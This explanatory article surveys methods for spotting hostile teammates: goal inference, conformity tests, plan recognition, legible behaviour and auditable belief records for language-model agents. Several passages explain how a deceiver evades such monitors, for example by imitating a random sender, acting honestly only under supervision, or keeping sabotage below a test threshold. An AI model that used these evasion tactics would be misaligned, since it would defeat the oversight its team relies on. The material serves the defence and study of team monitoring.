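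The same reasoning applies to the pallet. Suppose B was due to use the south aisles today, but a supervisor switched it to the north aisles at noon, and there is one chance in five that A hasn't heard. A helper who hasn't heard will push the pallet north with probability 0.72, thinking that this clears B's way. The overall probability that a helper pushes it north is therefore 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.72, or about 0.15, instead of 0.01. With the same priors as before, the probability that A is a hinderer becomes:

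| Pushes north | Observer assumes A has heard | Observer allows for ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 55% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 81% | 4.2% |

After one push, the most probable explanation (79%) is that A is a helper who has not heard about the change. Further pushes add almost no evidence, because the same false belief explains them all. The observer would learn more by telling A about the change. If A pushes the pallet north once, hears about the change and then pushes it north again, the probability that A is hostile rises from 3.5% to 42%.

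The result depends heavily on the prior probability that A had missed the news. If it were 1%, a single push would leave the probability of hostility at 16%, close to the 19% for an observer who ignores the possibility that A had missed it. An observer therefore needs to know what a teammate has seen and heard, as well as what it has done.

Experiments suggest that people allow for false beliefs when they infer what an agent wants. Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate an agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 versions of the food-truck story. The full model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a reduced model, in which the agent always knows the truth, the correlation for beliefs was −0.02, as one would expect, but the correlation for desires also fell, to 0.72. Leaving out false beliefs therefore distorts the inference about desires,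 and an observer who does so can take a teammate's mistake for malice. A model based on the agent's motion did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62.

Sometimes the observer lacks information that the agent has. In a second experiment, people couldn't see where three food carts stood and had to infer their locations from the path of an agent who could see them. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91. In the warehouse, a teammate who blocks an aisle that looks clear may have seen a spill that the observer can't.

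Even infants seem to consider what an agent knows when judging whether it helps. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) showed puppet plays to 90 ten-month-olds. A lion repeatedly picked one of two toys, and then doors blocked its way to both. One elephant lifted the door to the toy the lion had picked, and a second elephant lifted the door to the other. When the elephants had watched the lion choose, 24 of 30 infants later reached for the elephant that had lifted the door to the picked toy. Only 14 of 30 did so when the elephants had been offstage during the choice, and 14 of 30 when the lion had earlier had only one toy available and so had shown no preference.

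The elephants' actions were identical in all three groups, so a preference for some visible feature of the door-lifting cannot explain why the groups differed. Hamlin and colleagues had predicted the pattern with a version of the help-or-hinder model in which the observer infers what each elephant could know about the lion. A version that assumed the elephants always knew what the infant knew wrongly predicted a preference in the second group too. However, the puppet an infant reaches for is only indirect evidence of how the infant reasons.

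### Alliances among three or more

With only two agents, the observer needs one weight for each agent's attitude to the other. With three, B and C may be working together while A works alone, or all three may be on the same side. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, describe such arrangements with what they call Composable Team Hierarchies. They build these from two kinds of planning:

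- Best response: an agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as predictable parts of its surroundings.
- Joint planning: the members of a group act as if a single controller were moving them all to maximise the sum of their rewards.

A third operation, replacement, builds the behaviour worked out for some of the agents into the environment, which leaves a smaller game for the rest. The observer can repeat these operations to describe complicated relationships, such as A planning around an alliance of B and C, who are themselves planning around a naive version of A. Each hierarchy gives a value to every action A could take. The observer turns these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula and applies Bayes' rule after each move.

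The researchers tested this on hunting scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag was worth 20 points, shared among its captors, but at least two hunters had to reach it at the same time. The first catch ended the game. 37 people watched nine scenes and, at three points in each, rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. This gave 81 average ratings to compare with the model.

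The model's judgements closely matched people's whether all three hunters, two or none were cooperating, and a single move was often enough to reveal an alliance. In one scene, hunter A seems to be following B towards a stag but then turns back for a hare, and that reversal changed both people's and the model's judgements. In another, people judged B and C to be a team sooner than the model did. The model started with equal probability on every hierarchy, and giving cooperation a higher prior brought it closer to the human ratings.

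In a second test on the same scenes, people predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with theirs, and it did better than a version without joint planning.

The hierarchies are less suited to finding a saboteur. Joint planning gives every ally's reward the same positive weight, and best response gives other agents' rewards a weight of zero, so the system has no way to represent a negative weight. Suppose two hunters are about to corner a stag, worth 10 points to each, and the third grabs a hare and ends the game. The model would classify the third hunter as working alone, whether it wanted the hare or wanted to deprive the others of the stag. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't easily capture disliking or punishment, and they planned to add operations for them. They also note that the computation scales poorly with the number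 of agents.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance which goals and beliefs the agents might have. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to do this instead. The model extracts each agent's actions from a description of a scene and proposes the smallest set of mental variables that could answer the question, such as a goal alone. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that link them, for example how likely an action is given a goal. An ordinary Bayesian calculation then combines the estimates.

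If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds a variable, such as a belief, or takes an earlier step of the story into account. It chooses between models by a score:

U = −H − α · n

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty. n is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each one. The score therefore rewards confident answers and simple models. That is risky when the question is whether someone is hostile, because a model can be confident for the wrong reason. In the pallet example, the model that left out ignorance gave hostility a probability of 81% after three pushes, and more pushes would raise that figure. If AutoToM began with such a model, it might stop before testing whether A had missed the news. Zhang and colleagues list failure to recognise a relevant variable among the method's limitations.

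They tested AutoToM on several sets of questions about mental states. One of these, *MuMA-ToM* (2024), deals directly with helping and hindering. It contains 225 interactions between two agents in simulated homes, and its questions ask what an agent believes, whether it is helping, hindering or acting independently, and what it thinks the other agent wants. The results on this set were:

| Method | Correct answers |
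|---|---|
| AutoToM | 81.4% |
| AutoToM, with variables chosen by people | 84.0% |
| LIMP | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 63.6% |
| BIP-ALM | 33.9% |

LIMP and BIP-ALM are earlier methods that combine inverse planning with a language model, and people had to specify their variables by hand. BIP-ALM had scored 76.7% on questions about one person alone in a house, so a method that works for individual goals may fail on questions about two people. Because AutoToM used GPT-4o for its own estimates, the Bayesian structure accounts for its lead of about 18 points over GPT-4o alone. The comparison included no language model newer than early 2025, so it doesn't show what current models can do unaided.

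It is also unclear how well such scores measure the ability to detect hostile intent. In one *MuMA-ToM* question, John asks Mary where the beer is, and she tells him where to look. If the beer is not there, she may have been mistaken while trying to help, or she may have misled him deliberately. The question stipulates that Mary is trying to hinder John. Only her belief then has to be inferred, whereas an observer of a real team would have to infer both a teammate's intent and its beliefs.

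The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the set covers only two agents and three social goals, and that benchmarks of this kind rely on household scenes and synthetic video. Other recent tests, such as the walks to a destination in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, do not cover attitude.

The 81.4% is an average over all three kinds of question, so it doesn't show how often AutoToM mistakes a helper for a hinderer. That rate would matter a lot in a team where hinderers are rare. If one teammate in a hundred were a hinderer, and an observer judged both helpers and hinderers correctly 81% of the time, only about 4% of the teammates it accused would be hinderers.

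## Testing conduct against what an honest teammate would do

A team usually knows its own work better than the ways somebody could sabotage it. A warehouse manager who designed the job and watches people do it every day can describe how an honest worker moves stock, but nobody could list everything a saboteur might want. A conformity test therefore checks only for departures from honest work, without specifying hostile goals.

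Testing conduct against what an honest teammate would do can catch adversaries that comparing goals misses. The hostile teammate that alternates between blocking and clearing aisles never shifts the odds of hostility, but after 20 steps it has blocked 10 aisles. If honest teammates block an aisle by mistake in 12% of steps, fewer than one in 25,000 would block 10 or more in 20 steps. The observer can conclude that the teammate is not working honestly without knowing what it is trying to do.

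### Watching a team for disagreement

*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2000) applied the idea to simulated helicopter pilots. In one run, two attackers and a scout were to fly to a way-point, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the way-point and flew on with the scout. None of the pilots noticed. People watching such runs usually spotted the problem quickly, even without knowing the plan, because one attacker had landed and the other had not.

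Their monitoring program makes the same comparison. All members should be carrying out the same team plan at any moment. The observer uses plan recognition to find the plans that fit each member's behaviour. If two members are following different team plans, something has gone wrong.

Several plans often fit the same behaviour. A landed attacker may be waiting at the way-point or obeying an order to halt, and a scout flying forward may be scouting or may have missed the way-point. A charitable observer chooses the interpretation in which members follow the fewest different plans. For teams without sub-teams, Kaminka and Tambe prove that this never causes a false alarm, provided that the observer always considers each member's true plan. A suspicious observer chooses the interpretation with the most different plans and never misses a disagreement. Kaminka and Tambe also prove that no fixed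 rule based only on how far the members seem to agree can avoid both errors. If a member would act the same under the others' plan and a different one, the observer cannot tell which it is following, so the rule gives the same answer either way.

The test covered all eight combinations of pilots missing the way-point, and the team was in disagreement in six of them. Using the charitable interpretation, an attacker monitoring the team detected four of the six disagreements and raised no false alarms. Using the suspicious one, it detected all six but raised false alarms in the other two cases. An observer who used both interpretations and investigated only when they conflicted would investigate four of the eight cases.

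If every member watches the others, the charitable interpretation can be enough to detect disagreements. This requires that, for any two team plans, at least one member visibly behaves differently under them. The scout detected both of the disagreements that the attacker had missed, because it could see that the attackers' behaviour did not fit its own plan.

These guarantees cover broken sensors and radios, but a hostile member can undermine them. In one of the two missed cases, only the scout has failed to notice the way-point. It flies forward, as it should, so the attackers see nothing wrong, and only the scout can tell from the landed attackers that the team has split. A hostile scout would not report the split, as an honest one would. It could also find the enemy and never say so. All three pilots would then keep following the same plan indefinitely, and the program would detect no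 disagreement.

### Two routes to suspicion

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish two ways of using plan recognition against an adversary. In suspicious plan recognition, the observer has a library that includes plans known to be harmful, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowd, and looks for the plan that best explains the behaviour. This suits threats that people can describe in advance, such as a fight. In anomalous plan recognition, the library contains only normal behaviour, and the observer checks whether anything in it explains what was seen. This suits threats such as a terrorist attack on an airport, which have few recorded examples and too many possible preparations to list.

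Checking whether any normal plan fits a teammate's behaviour is quicker than ranking the plans. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's program marks the plans that match each new observation and are consistent with the earlier observations. If no plan meets both conditions, the program reports an anomaly.

For surveillance video, the library consists of recorded paths, each stored as a sequence of squares on the floor. The size of the squares determines how strict the test is. If they are too small, an honest person who walks slightly to one side looks anomalous. If they are too large, quite different paths count as the same. A team using a conformity test therefore needs to know how much honest members vary as well as what they typically do.

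Some dangerous behaviour is also common. Travellers put suitcases down all the time, so a library of normal behaviour has to include it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore add a second stage for behaviour that passes the first, in which they rank the possible explanations by expected cost:

expected cost = probability of the explanation × cost to the observer if it is true

In the earlier example, three steps towards the fuse box raised the probability of sabotage to only 4.8%. If a power cut would cost the team 10,000, the expected cost is 480, so it is worth paying 100 to send somebody to look, even though the worker is probably going to the packing station. *Detection of suspicious behavior from a sparse set of multiagent interactions* extends this approach to cases where no single event is conclusive, by combining several events into a degree of suspicion.

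Anomaly detection compares behaviour with a library of good plans, but Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that there is no generally accepted way to measure how badly behaviour fails to match one. An observer who instead compares behaviour with a harmful plan can be more confident that it is harmful the better it matches.

### Measuring the mismatch

If the observer can state how likely an honest teammate is to take each action, it can calculate a p-value, which is the probability that honest behaviour would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The figure of one in 25,000 was a rough p-value. Counting blocks was enough in that example because an honest teammate's probabilities never changed. In most tasks, they depend on the situation and on what other members have just done.

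Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for this harder case. It starts with score functions, which measure how well a sequence of actions fits the probabilities under the hypothesis. They used three:

- The first divides the probability of each action taken by the probability of the likeliest action, then averages over the steps. In the aisle example, clearing scores 1 and blocking scores 0.14.
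- The second measures how close the probability of each action taken is to the probabilities of actions drawn at random from the hypothesis.
- The third compares how often the agent took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicts it.

A score means little without something to compare it with. The observer therefore uses the hypothesis to simulate what an honest agent might have done in the same situations, and subtracts the simulated score from the observed one:

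T = (1/t) · Σ Σ w_k · [z_k(observed) − z_k(simulated)]

Here t is the number of actions so far and z_k is the k-th score function, with weight w_k. One sum runs over the score functions and the other over time. The scores at each point in time are computed from all the actions up to then.

The observer also needs to know how much T varies when the hypothesis is true. It simulates more honest records, calculates T with each in place of the observed record, and fits a curve to the results. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the distribution of T may be lopsided until many actions have accumulated. The observer refits the curve as the interaction continues. The approximate p-value is the height of the curve at the observed T divided by its height at the peak. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy rejected the hypothesis when the p-value fell below 0.01.

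The first experiments used agents that acted at random, with probabilities that changed at every step. There were 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the observer had the correct hypothesis in half of them and a wrong one in the rest. With most combinations of scores, the test gave the right answer at close to 100% of steps, even when the agents had 20 possible actions. Fifty simulated records were enough, and ten still gave an average accuracy of about 90%.

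On its own, the third score did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because all these random agents use each action about equally often in the long run. A saboteur could exploit the same weakness by blocking one aisle in eight, as an honest teammate does, but always choosing the busiest. To catch it, the observer would need a hypothesis about how often honest teammates block busy aisles.

The test was less reliable with agents that reacted to each other. Across 78 simple two-player games, it generally accepted correct hypotheses but was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones. Some of these agents followed decision trees, in which each branch depends on what the other player did earlier. If the observer never makes the moves that lead to a branch, it cannot discover that its hypothesis is wrong there. Accuracy improved considerably when the observer played at random and so reached more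 branches, though it remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks.

A teammate that works honestly whenever a supervisor is near will pass any test that compares its supervised conduct with what an honest teammate would do. This seriously limits the use of such tests for detecting an adversary. The observer would have to vary the supervision and compare the results.

If one teammate in a hundred is hostile, a test with a threshold of 0.01 will flag about as many honest teammates by chance as there are hostile ones to catch, so a low p-value does not by itself show that a teammate is probably hostile. Testing again after every action produces more false alarms, unless the test remains valid at any stopping time. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy think p-values should be combined with other evidence.

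### Detecting a deeper reasoner

An adversary may understand how the observer thinks and plan around it. Researchers describe this using depth of mentalising, the number of levels at which an agent reasons about other agents' reasoning. An agent at depth −1 doesn't model others. An agent at depth 0 assumes others are at depth −1, an agent at depth 1 assumes they are at depth 0, and so on. An agent therefore can't accurately model anyone who reasons more deeply than it does.

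*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an agent can still notice when its predictions fail. Its method, the ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), adds anomaly detection to the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of planning when other agents' goals and beliefs are uncertain. Aleph stands for the agents that the observer cannot model.

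The test of this method used the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers a share to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver, at depth 0, expects one of three senders. Two start with low offers and raise them after a refusal, each up to its own limit, while the third makes offers at random. Refusing low offers makes sense with the first two but has no effect on the random sender's offers, so the receiver's best policy with that sender is to accept every offer.

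A sender at depth 1 takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which neither bargaining sender would be likely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't reveal the pretence, because a random sender is as likely to produce them as any other sequence. The receiver continues to accept, and the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's limit.

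The ℵ-IPOMDP runs two checks on every kind of sender the receiver has in mind:

- Typical behaviour: the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than these, it is not typical. Repeated low offers compress too well to look random.
- Expected reward: the receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that kind of sender and checks whether its actual total falls within the usual range.

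If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out all three kinds, it stops modelling the sender and refuses every further offer, even though doing so harms the receiver itself.

With these checks, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceptive sender knew how the checks worked. It still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total plausible to avoid triggering a refusal. The improvement therefore came largely from deterrence, and the receiver never learned what the sender was really doing.

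With strict settings, the checks often led the receiver to mistake a truly random sender for an impostor and refuse offers it should have accepted. No single setting worked best against every sender.

The other test was a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two payoff tables applied throughout, and only the row player knew which one. The amounts below are the row player's payoffs.

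| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table applies. A row player who ignores the opponent's reasoning prefers the top row, because its average payoff is higher, and a column player at depth 0 can infer the table from that choice. A row player at depth 1 bluffs by playing the bottom row, as if the second table applied. The column player then chooses left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. A column player at depth 2 recognises the bluff and chooses right, so the bluffer loses 2. The bluffer can't model such an opponent, so it attributes the column player's unexpected choices to random error and keeps losing.

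The players saw their payoffs only at the end, so Alon and colleagues could not use the reward check here, but the check on typical behaviour was enough. The row player noticed that the column player was acting out of character and switched to the top row, which has the best worst case. The column player responded by choosing the middle column, and both players ended up with zero. The row player, which the check protected, had also been trying to deceive its opponent.

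### From a flag to an inquiry

Researchers who prefer to infer goals can object that a departure from honest behaviour does not reveal its purpose. The attacker that flew past the way-point had a broken sensor, but a traitor going to warn the enemy might have flown the same route. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reason about a deceiver's intentions or plans, and that it may react to a simple error in the observer's model. It can even react to a partner who is more generous than expected.

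Conduct that differs from what an honest teammate would do need only start an inquiry. After detecting a disagreement, Kaminka and Tambe's program looks for the beliefs behind it. It infers that a pilot still flying the route has not detected the way-point, since it would otherwise have stopped, and that a pilot that has just landed to wait has detected it. The pilots can then resolve that one disagreement between them. In another run, the scout wrongly concluded that both attackers had received an order to halt. They had never received the scout's message, but the scout was right that the team had split. A wrong explanation matters less if somebody checks it before acting on it, although a hostile teammate may lie when asked.

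A flag also gives goal inference a higher prior that the teammate is hostile. If 1% of the team is hostile and a test with a threshold of 0.01 catches every hostile teammate, about half of those it flags are hostile. If it catches only half of the hostile teammates, about a third of those it flags are hostile. The observer then needs less evidence to reach a confident verdict, but that evidence must come from new observations, because reusing the behaviour that triggered the flag would overstate the evidence.

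None of this helps if the adversary never triggers a flag, but avoiding one limits the damage it can do. At a threshold of 0.01, a hostile teammate can block up to six of 20 aisles without failing a test that simply counts blocked aisles. An honest teammate blocks between two and three on average, and a hostile one blocks about 18 if it makes no effort to hide. Over 2,000 aisles, the hostile teammate has to keep its rate below about 14%, only slightly above the honest rate of 12%. It can still choose which aisles to block, so the team's losses also depend on how precisely the observer knows where honest mistakes occur.

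## Making honest conduct easier to recognise

An observer who infers goals or tests for conformity can use only what teammates happen to do. If honest and hostile members often act alike, the observer can't tell them apart by calculating better. But most members of a team are honest and want the observer to know it. The team can therefore ask them to choose, from equally good ways of doing a job, the one a saboteur would be least likely to choose.

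In the warehouse with the packing station and the fuse box, a first step east raised the probability of sabotage only from 1% to 1.7%, because an honest worker was equally likely to start east or north. Suppose the team now agrees that anyone going to the packing station starts north, and honest members forget one time in 20. A step east is then 17.6 times as likely from a saboteur as from an honest member (0.88 / 0.05), and it raises the probability of sabotage to 15%. Starting north doesn't make an honest member's route any longer. The agreement works as long as the saboteur doesn't start north too.

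### Legibility and predictability

Legibility is the degree to which actions let an observer who doesn't know the agent's true goal identify it early. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two boxes side by side. Someone who knows the target expects a straight reach, but for most of the way a straight reach could end at either box. If the arm first swings out to the left, an observer can identify the target sooner, although the movement is longer and less expected.

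Dragan and colleagues measure predictability by the cost of the whole path: the cheaper the path, the more predictable it is. For legibility, they need a model of what the observer infers along the way:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C + V_G(now) − V_G(start)])

C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given place. The bracket is therefore the detour the agent would have made if G were its goal. The legibility of a path is the weighted average of the probability the observer gives to the true goal G*:

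legibility = Σ f(t) · P(G* | path up to t) / Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments, for example the time remaining. (For a robot arm, which moves continuously, integrals replace the sums.)

The packing station is three squares east and three north of the start, and the fuse box is three squares east. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability it gives to the packing station after each step is:

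| Route to the packing station | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North three times, then east | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| East three times, then north | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The first route has a legibility of 0.95 and the second 0.58 when the weight is the number of remaining steps. Both have a cost of 6, so they are equally predictable by this measure. Choosing the more legible route therefore doesn't reduce predictability here, although greater legibility does reduce it in the example with the two boxes.

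Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then had a program search for more legible robot movements, while limiting how far they could depart from what people expect. In studies with novice users, legibility increased significantly within the limit. Beyond it, people found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

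An observer who uses a conformity test has a similar reason to want a limit on exaggeration, because an honest member who exaggerates to make its goal clear may fail the test. The observer has to know about the norm and include it in its description of honest work.

### Changing the layout

A team can also change the surroundings so that ordinary efficient behaviour reveals the goal sooner. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) names this approach and measures how long a layout can hide an agent's goal. The measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for two different goals. An efficient agent can take at most that many steps before its goal is certain.

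In the warehouse the worst-case distinctiveness is 3, because the three steps east to the fuse box could also be the start of a shortest route to the packing station. A saboteur can therefore reach the fuse box before the observer is certain. A rail along the south wall that stops people from turning north at any of the three squares east of the start would reduce the figure to 0, because anyone going to the packing station would have to start north. Ten of the 20 shortest routes to the station would remain, and neither destination would be farther away.

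One barrier is sometimes enough to reveal a person's goal sooner. In an example from Keren and colleagues, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to a domestic gate on the left or an international gate on the right, each six steps away. They can take four steps straight ahead before they have to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance makes them turn at once, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

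Such improvements are not always available. Keren and colleagues searched four groups of test problems for actions to remove without making the best plan for any goal worse. Their better search method, given 30 minutes per problem, found an improvement in 47% of one group of grid problems, 21% of another, 14% of delivery problems and 9% of block-stacking problems. *Goal recognition design* in its original form can only remove actions. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also considers unblocking squares, which could give honest members a short route of their own.

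The guarantee holds only for agents that take no unnecessary steps. In Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, passengers in the same hall may take up to two extra steps. The worst-case distinctiveness then rises to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and the airport needs three barriers to return it to 0. An agent may use the extra steps to wander, but it can also use them to follow the route to another goal for as long as the limit allows. An observer who relied on the single barrier would then take the first turn as proof of the wrong destination.

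### Legible plans and what they cost

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström describe a way to find legible plans for any task that a standard planner can handle, not just walking. The planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. At each step of each plan, the method estimates what an observer would infer about the goal, comparing plan costs much as Ramírez and Geffner do. It then averages each plan's legibility over its steps, subtracts a penalty for the plan's length and chooses the plan with the highest score.

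The agent has to make this calculation from the observer's beliefs, which may be wrong. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot chooses a path over rough ground because, on the commander's map, that path leads away from the other rooms the robot might be heading for.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems in each of nine domains, with four possible goals per problem. The table shows results for five of the domains when the observer sees every action. Figures are relative to the optimal plan, so 1.00 means no change.

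| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Computer intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the most legible way to stack the blocks took over six times as long as the most efficient one, partly because the method could keep raising its score by repeating actions. In the kitchen, a modest gain in clarity took little extra effort. In the intrusion problems, no plan was clearer than the most efficient one. A team would therefore have to check each job before adopting a norm for it. The observers were simulated, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people for future work. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*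 (2015), provides some evidence from people working alongside a real robot. Predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared task, as well as subjective measures such as trust.

### Clear to friends, obscure to opponents

Opponents also learn from conduct that is easy to read. For example, a saboteur who can tell early that a colleague is going to the packing station knows how long the fuse box will be unguarded.

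Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, look for plans that reveal the goal to a friendly observer and hide it from a hostile one. They score a plan by

(goals the opponent still thinks possible − goals the friend still thinks possible) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of possible goals, and 1 is the best score. In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. That makes six possible pairs. The friend can look up barcodes that show which factory a package came from, while the opponent can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, the opponent still has six possibilities, and the score is (6 − 1) / 5 = 1. If it loads one from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the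 score falls to 0.4.

The method requires the two observers to have different sensors and the agent to know what each can detect. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that there is nothing to balance if both observers see the same things. A traitor usually sees what its teammates see, because it can look up the same barcodes. The team could hide a signal from the traitor only if it already knew which member that was.

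Changes to the layout can also help conceal goals. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes both goal transparency and goal privacy among the purposes of redesign. A hostile team member who helps decide where the shelves go could make everyone's movements harder to interpret.

### Records of what an agent believes

Some ambiguity comes from not knowing what a teammate believed when it acted. In the pallet example, after a single push that blocked a colleague's way, the probability that A was hostile was 19% if A had heard about the change of aisles, but only 3.5% if it might have missed the news. A reliable record of what A had heard would show which figure to use.

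Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose such records for teams of agents built on large language models. By a belief they mean a commitment that the agent stores and acts on, whatever may be going on inside the model. Each belief has a strength, a degree of uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating of the source's reliability and a score for how open it is to manipulation. When a message or document suggests a change, the system traces the evidence to its origin, so that five messages repeating one document count as one source. It then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and records the decision. The largest change in strength that it allows is:

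B = η · Q · (1 − u) · (1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η sets the scale. With η = 1, a well-supported claim (Q = 0.9, u = 0.2, r = 0.1) can change a belief by up to 0.65. An urgent claim with little support (Q = 0.3, u = 0.5, r = 0.8) can change it by at most 0.03.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype as a filter against manipulation. In one test, attackers tried over four rounds to plant unsupported beliefs in an agent, for example by repeating a claim or shifting its meaning a little at a time. The unprotected agent accepted the false belief in 74 of 240 cases. With the filter, it never did, and the filter blocked none of the 219 legitimate changes the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, the agent again accepted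 the false belief in 74 cases.

These results concern an honest agent that others try to mislead. The researchers did not test whether an observer could use the records to distinguish a hostile teammate from an honest one. They report fewer successful deceptions in Werewolf, a game in which some players conceal their role, but this result comes from a simulation with assumed probabilities, not from agents playing the game. They did not test forged evidence trails, which they leave to later work. Even an accurate record might not reveal a saboteur, because a saboteur may have correct beliefs about the warehouse and differ from its colleagues only in what it wants.

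### What a norm adds to the evidence

The aisle example shows how much a norm can help. Suppose honest members are rather careless (β = 1) and clear an aisle with probability 0.73, while hostile ones do so with probability 0.27. If the team then asks everyone to check each aisle before moving on, honest members clear an aisle with probability 0.88, while hostile ones stay at 0.27.

| | Without the norm | With the norm |
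|---|---|---|
| A clearing divides the odds of hostility by | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| A block multiplies the odds of hostility by | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Evidence per step from an honest member | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Evidence per step from a hostile member | 0.46 | 1.01 |
| Clearing rate that leaves the odds unchanged on average | 50% | 60% |

Each honest action now adds nearly twice as much evidence, and each hostile one more than twice as much. A hostile teammate that wants to keep the odds level has to clear 60% of the aisles instead of 50%, so it does more work for the team.

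Checking takes time, but here it is useful as well as easy to recognise as honest, and clear aisles save the team some of that time. A norm that exists only to send a signal, such as taking a detour, doesn't save any time.

The greater harm may be to honest members who have not heard of the norm. If a newcomer still clears 73% of aisles, the evidence of their honesty now grows by only 0.38 per step, down from 0.46 before anyone adopted the norm. A conformity test puts newcomers at a greater disadvantage. If honest members who follow the norm block 12% of aisles, a test with a threshold of 0.01 flags anyone who blocks seven or more of 20. It would flag fewer than one in 100 members who follow the norm, but about 28 in 100 honest newcomers.

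The observer could judge newcomers more leniently, but then a hostile teammate could clear 73% of aisles and be mistaken for a newcomer. It is safer to teach newcomers the norm and judge only what they do afterwards.

### When imitation fails

All these gains assume that adversaries don't follow the norm. If an adversary also clears 88% of aisles, its steps provide no evidence to distinguish it from an honest member. The mathematics of legibility can also help an imitator, since Dragan extends it to deception, where an agent moves so as to suggest a goal it doesn't have.

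A norm separates honest members from adversaries only if both of these conditions hold:

- cost of following it to an honest member ≤ what that member gains by being recognised;
- cost of following it to an adversary > what the adversary gains by passing for honest.

A saboteur can start north and still reach the fuse box in five steps instead of three, so starting north fails the second condition if cutting the power is worth more to the saboteur than the two extra steps. The norm then makes matters worse, because a saboteur that starts north looks more innocent than it would have without the norm. Its first step north lowers the probability of sabotage from 1% to 0.13%, compared with 0.24% without the norm.

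A hostile teammate loses more by imitating aisle clearing. By its own values, it loses 1 whenever it clears an aisle that it could have blocked. Raising its clearing rate from 27% to 88% loses it about 0.61 per aisle, or 12 over 20 aisles. Suppose the team gives members access to the fuse box once they have proved reliable, and that access is worth 50 to the adversary. The trial must then cover at least 82 aisles to deter it. If it misjudges the loss and imitates anyway, the team at least gets its aisles cleared.

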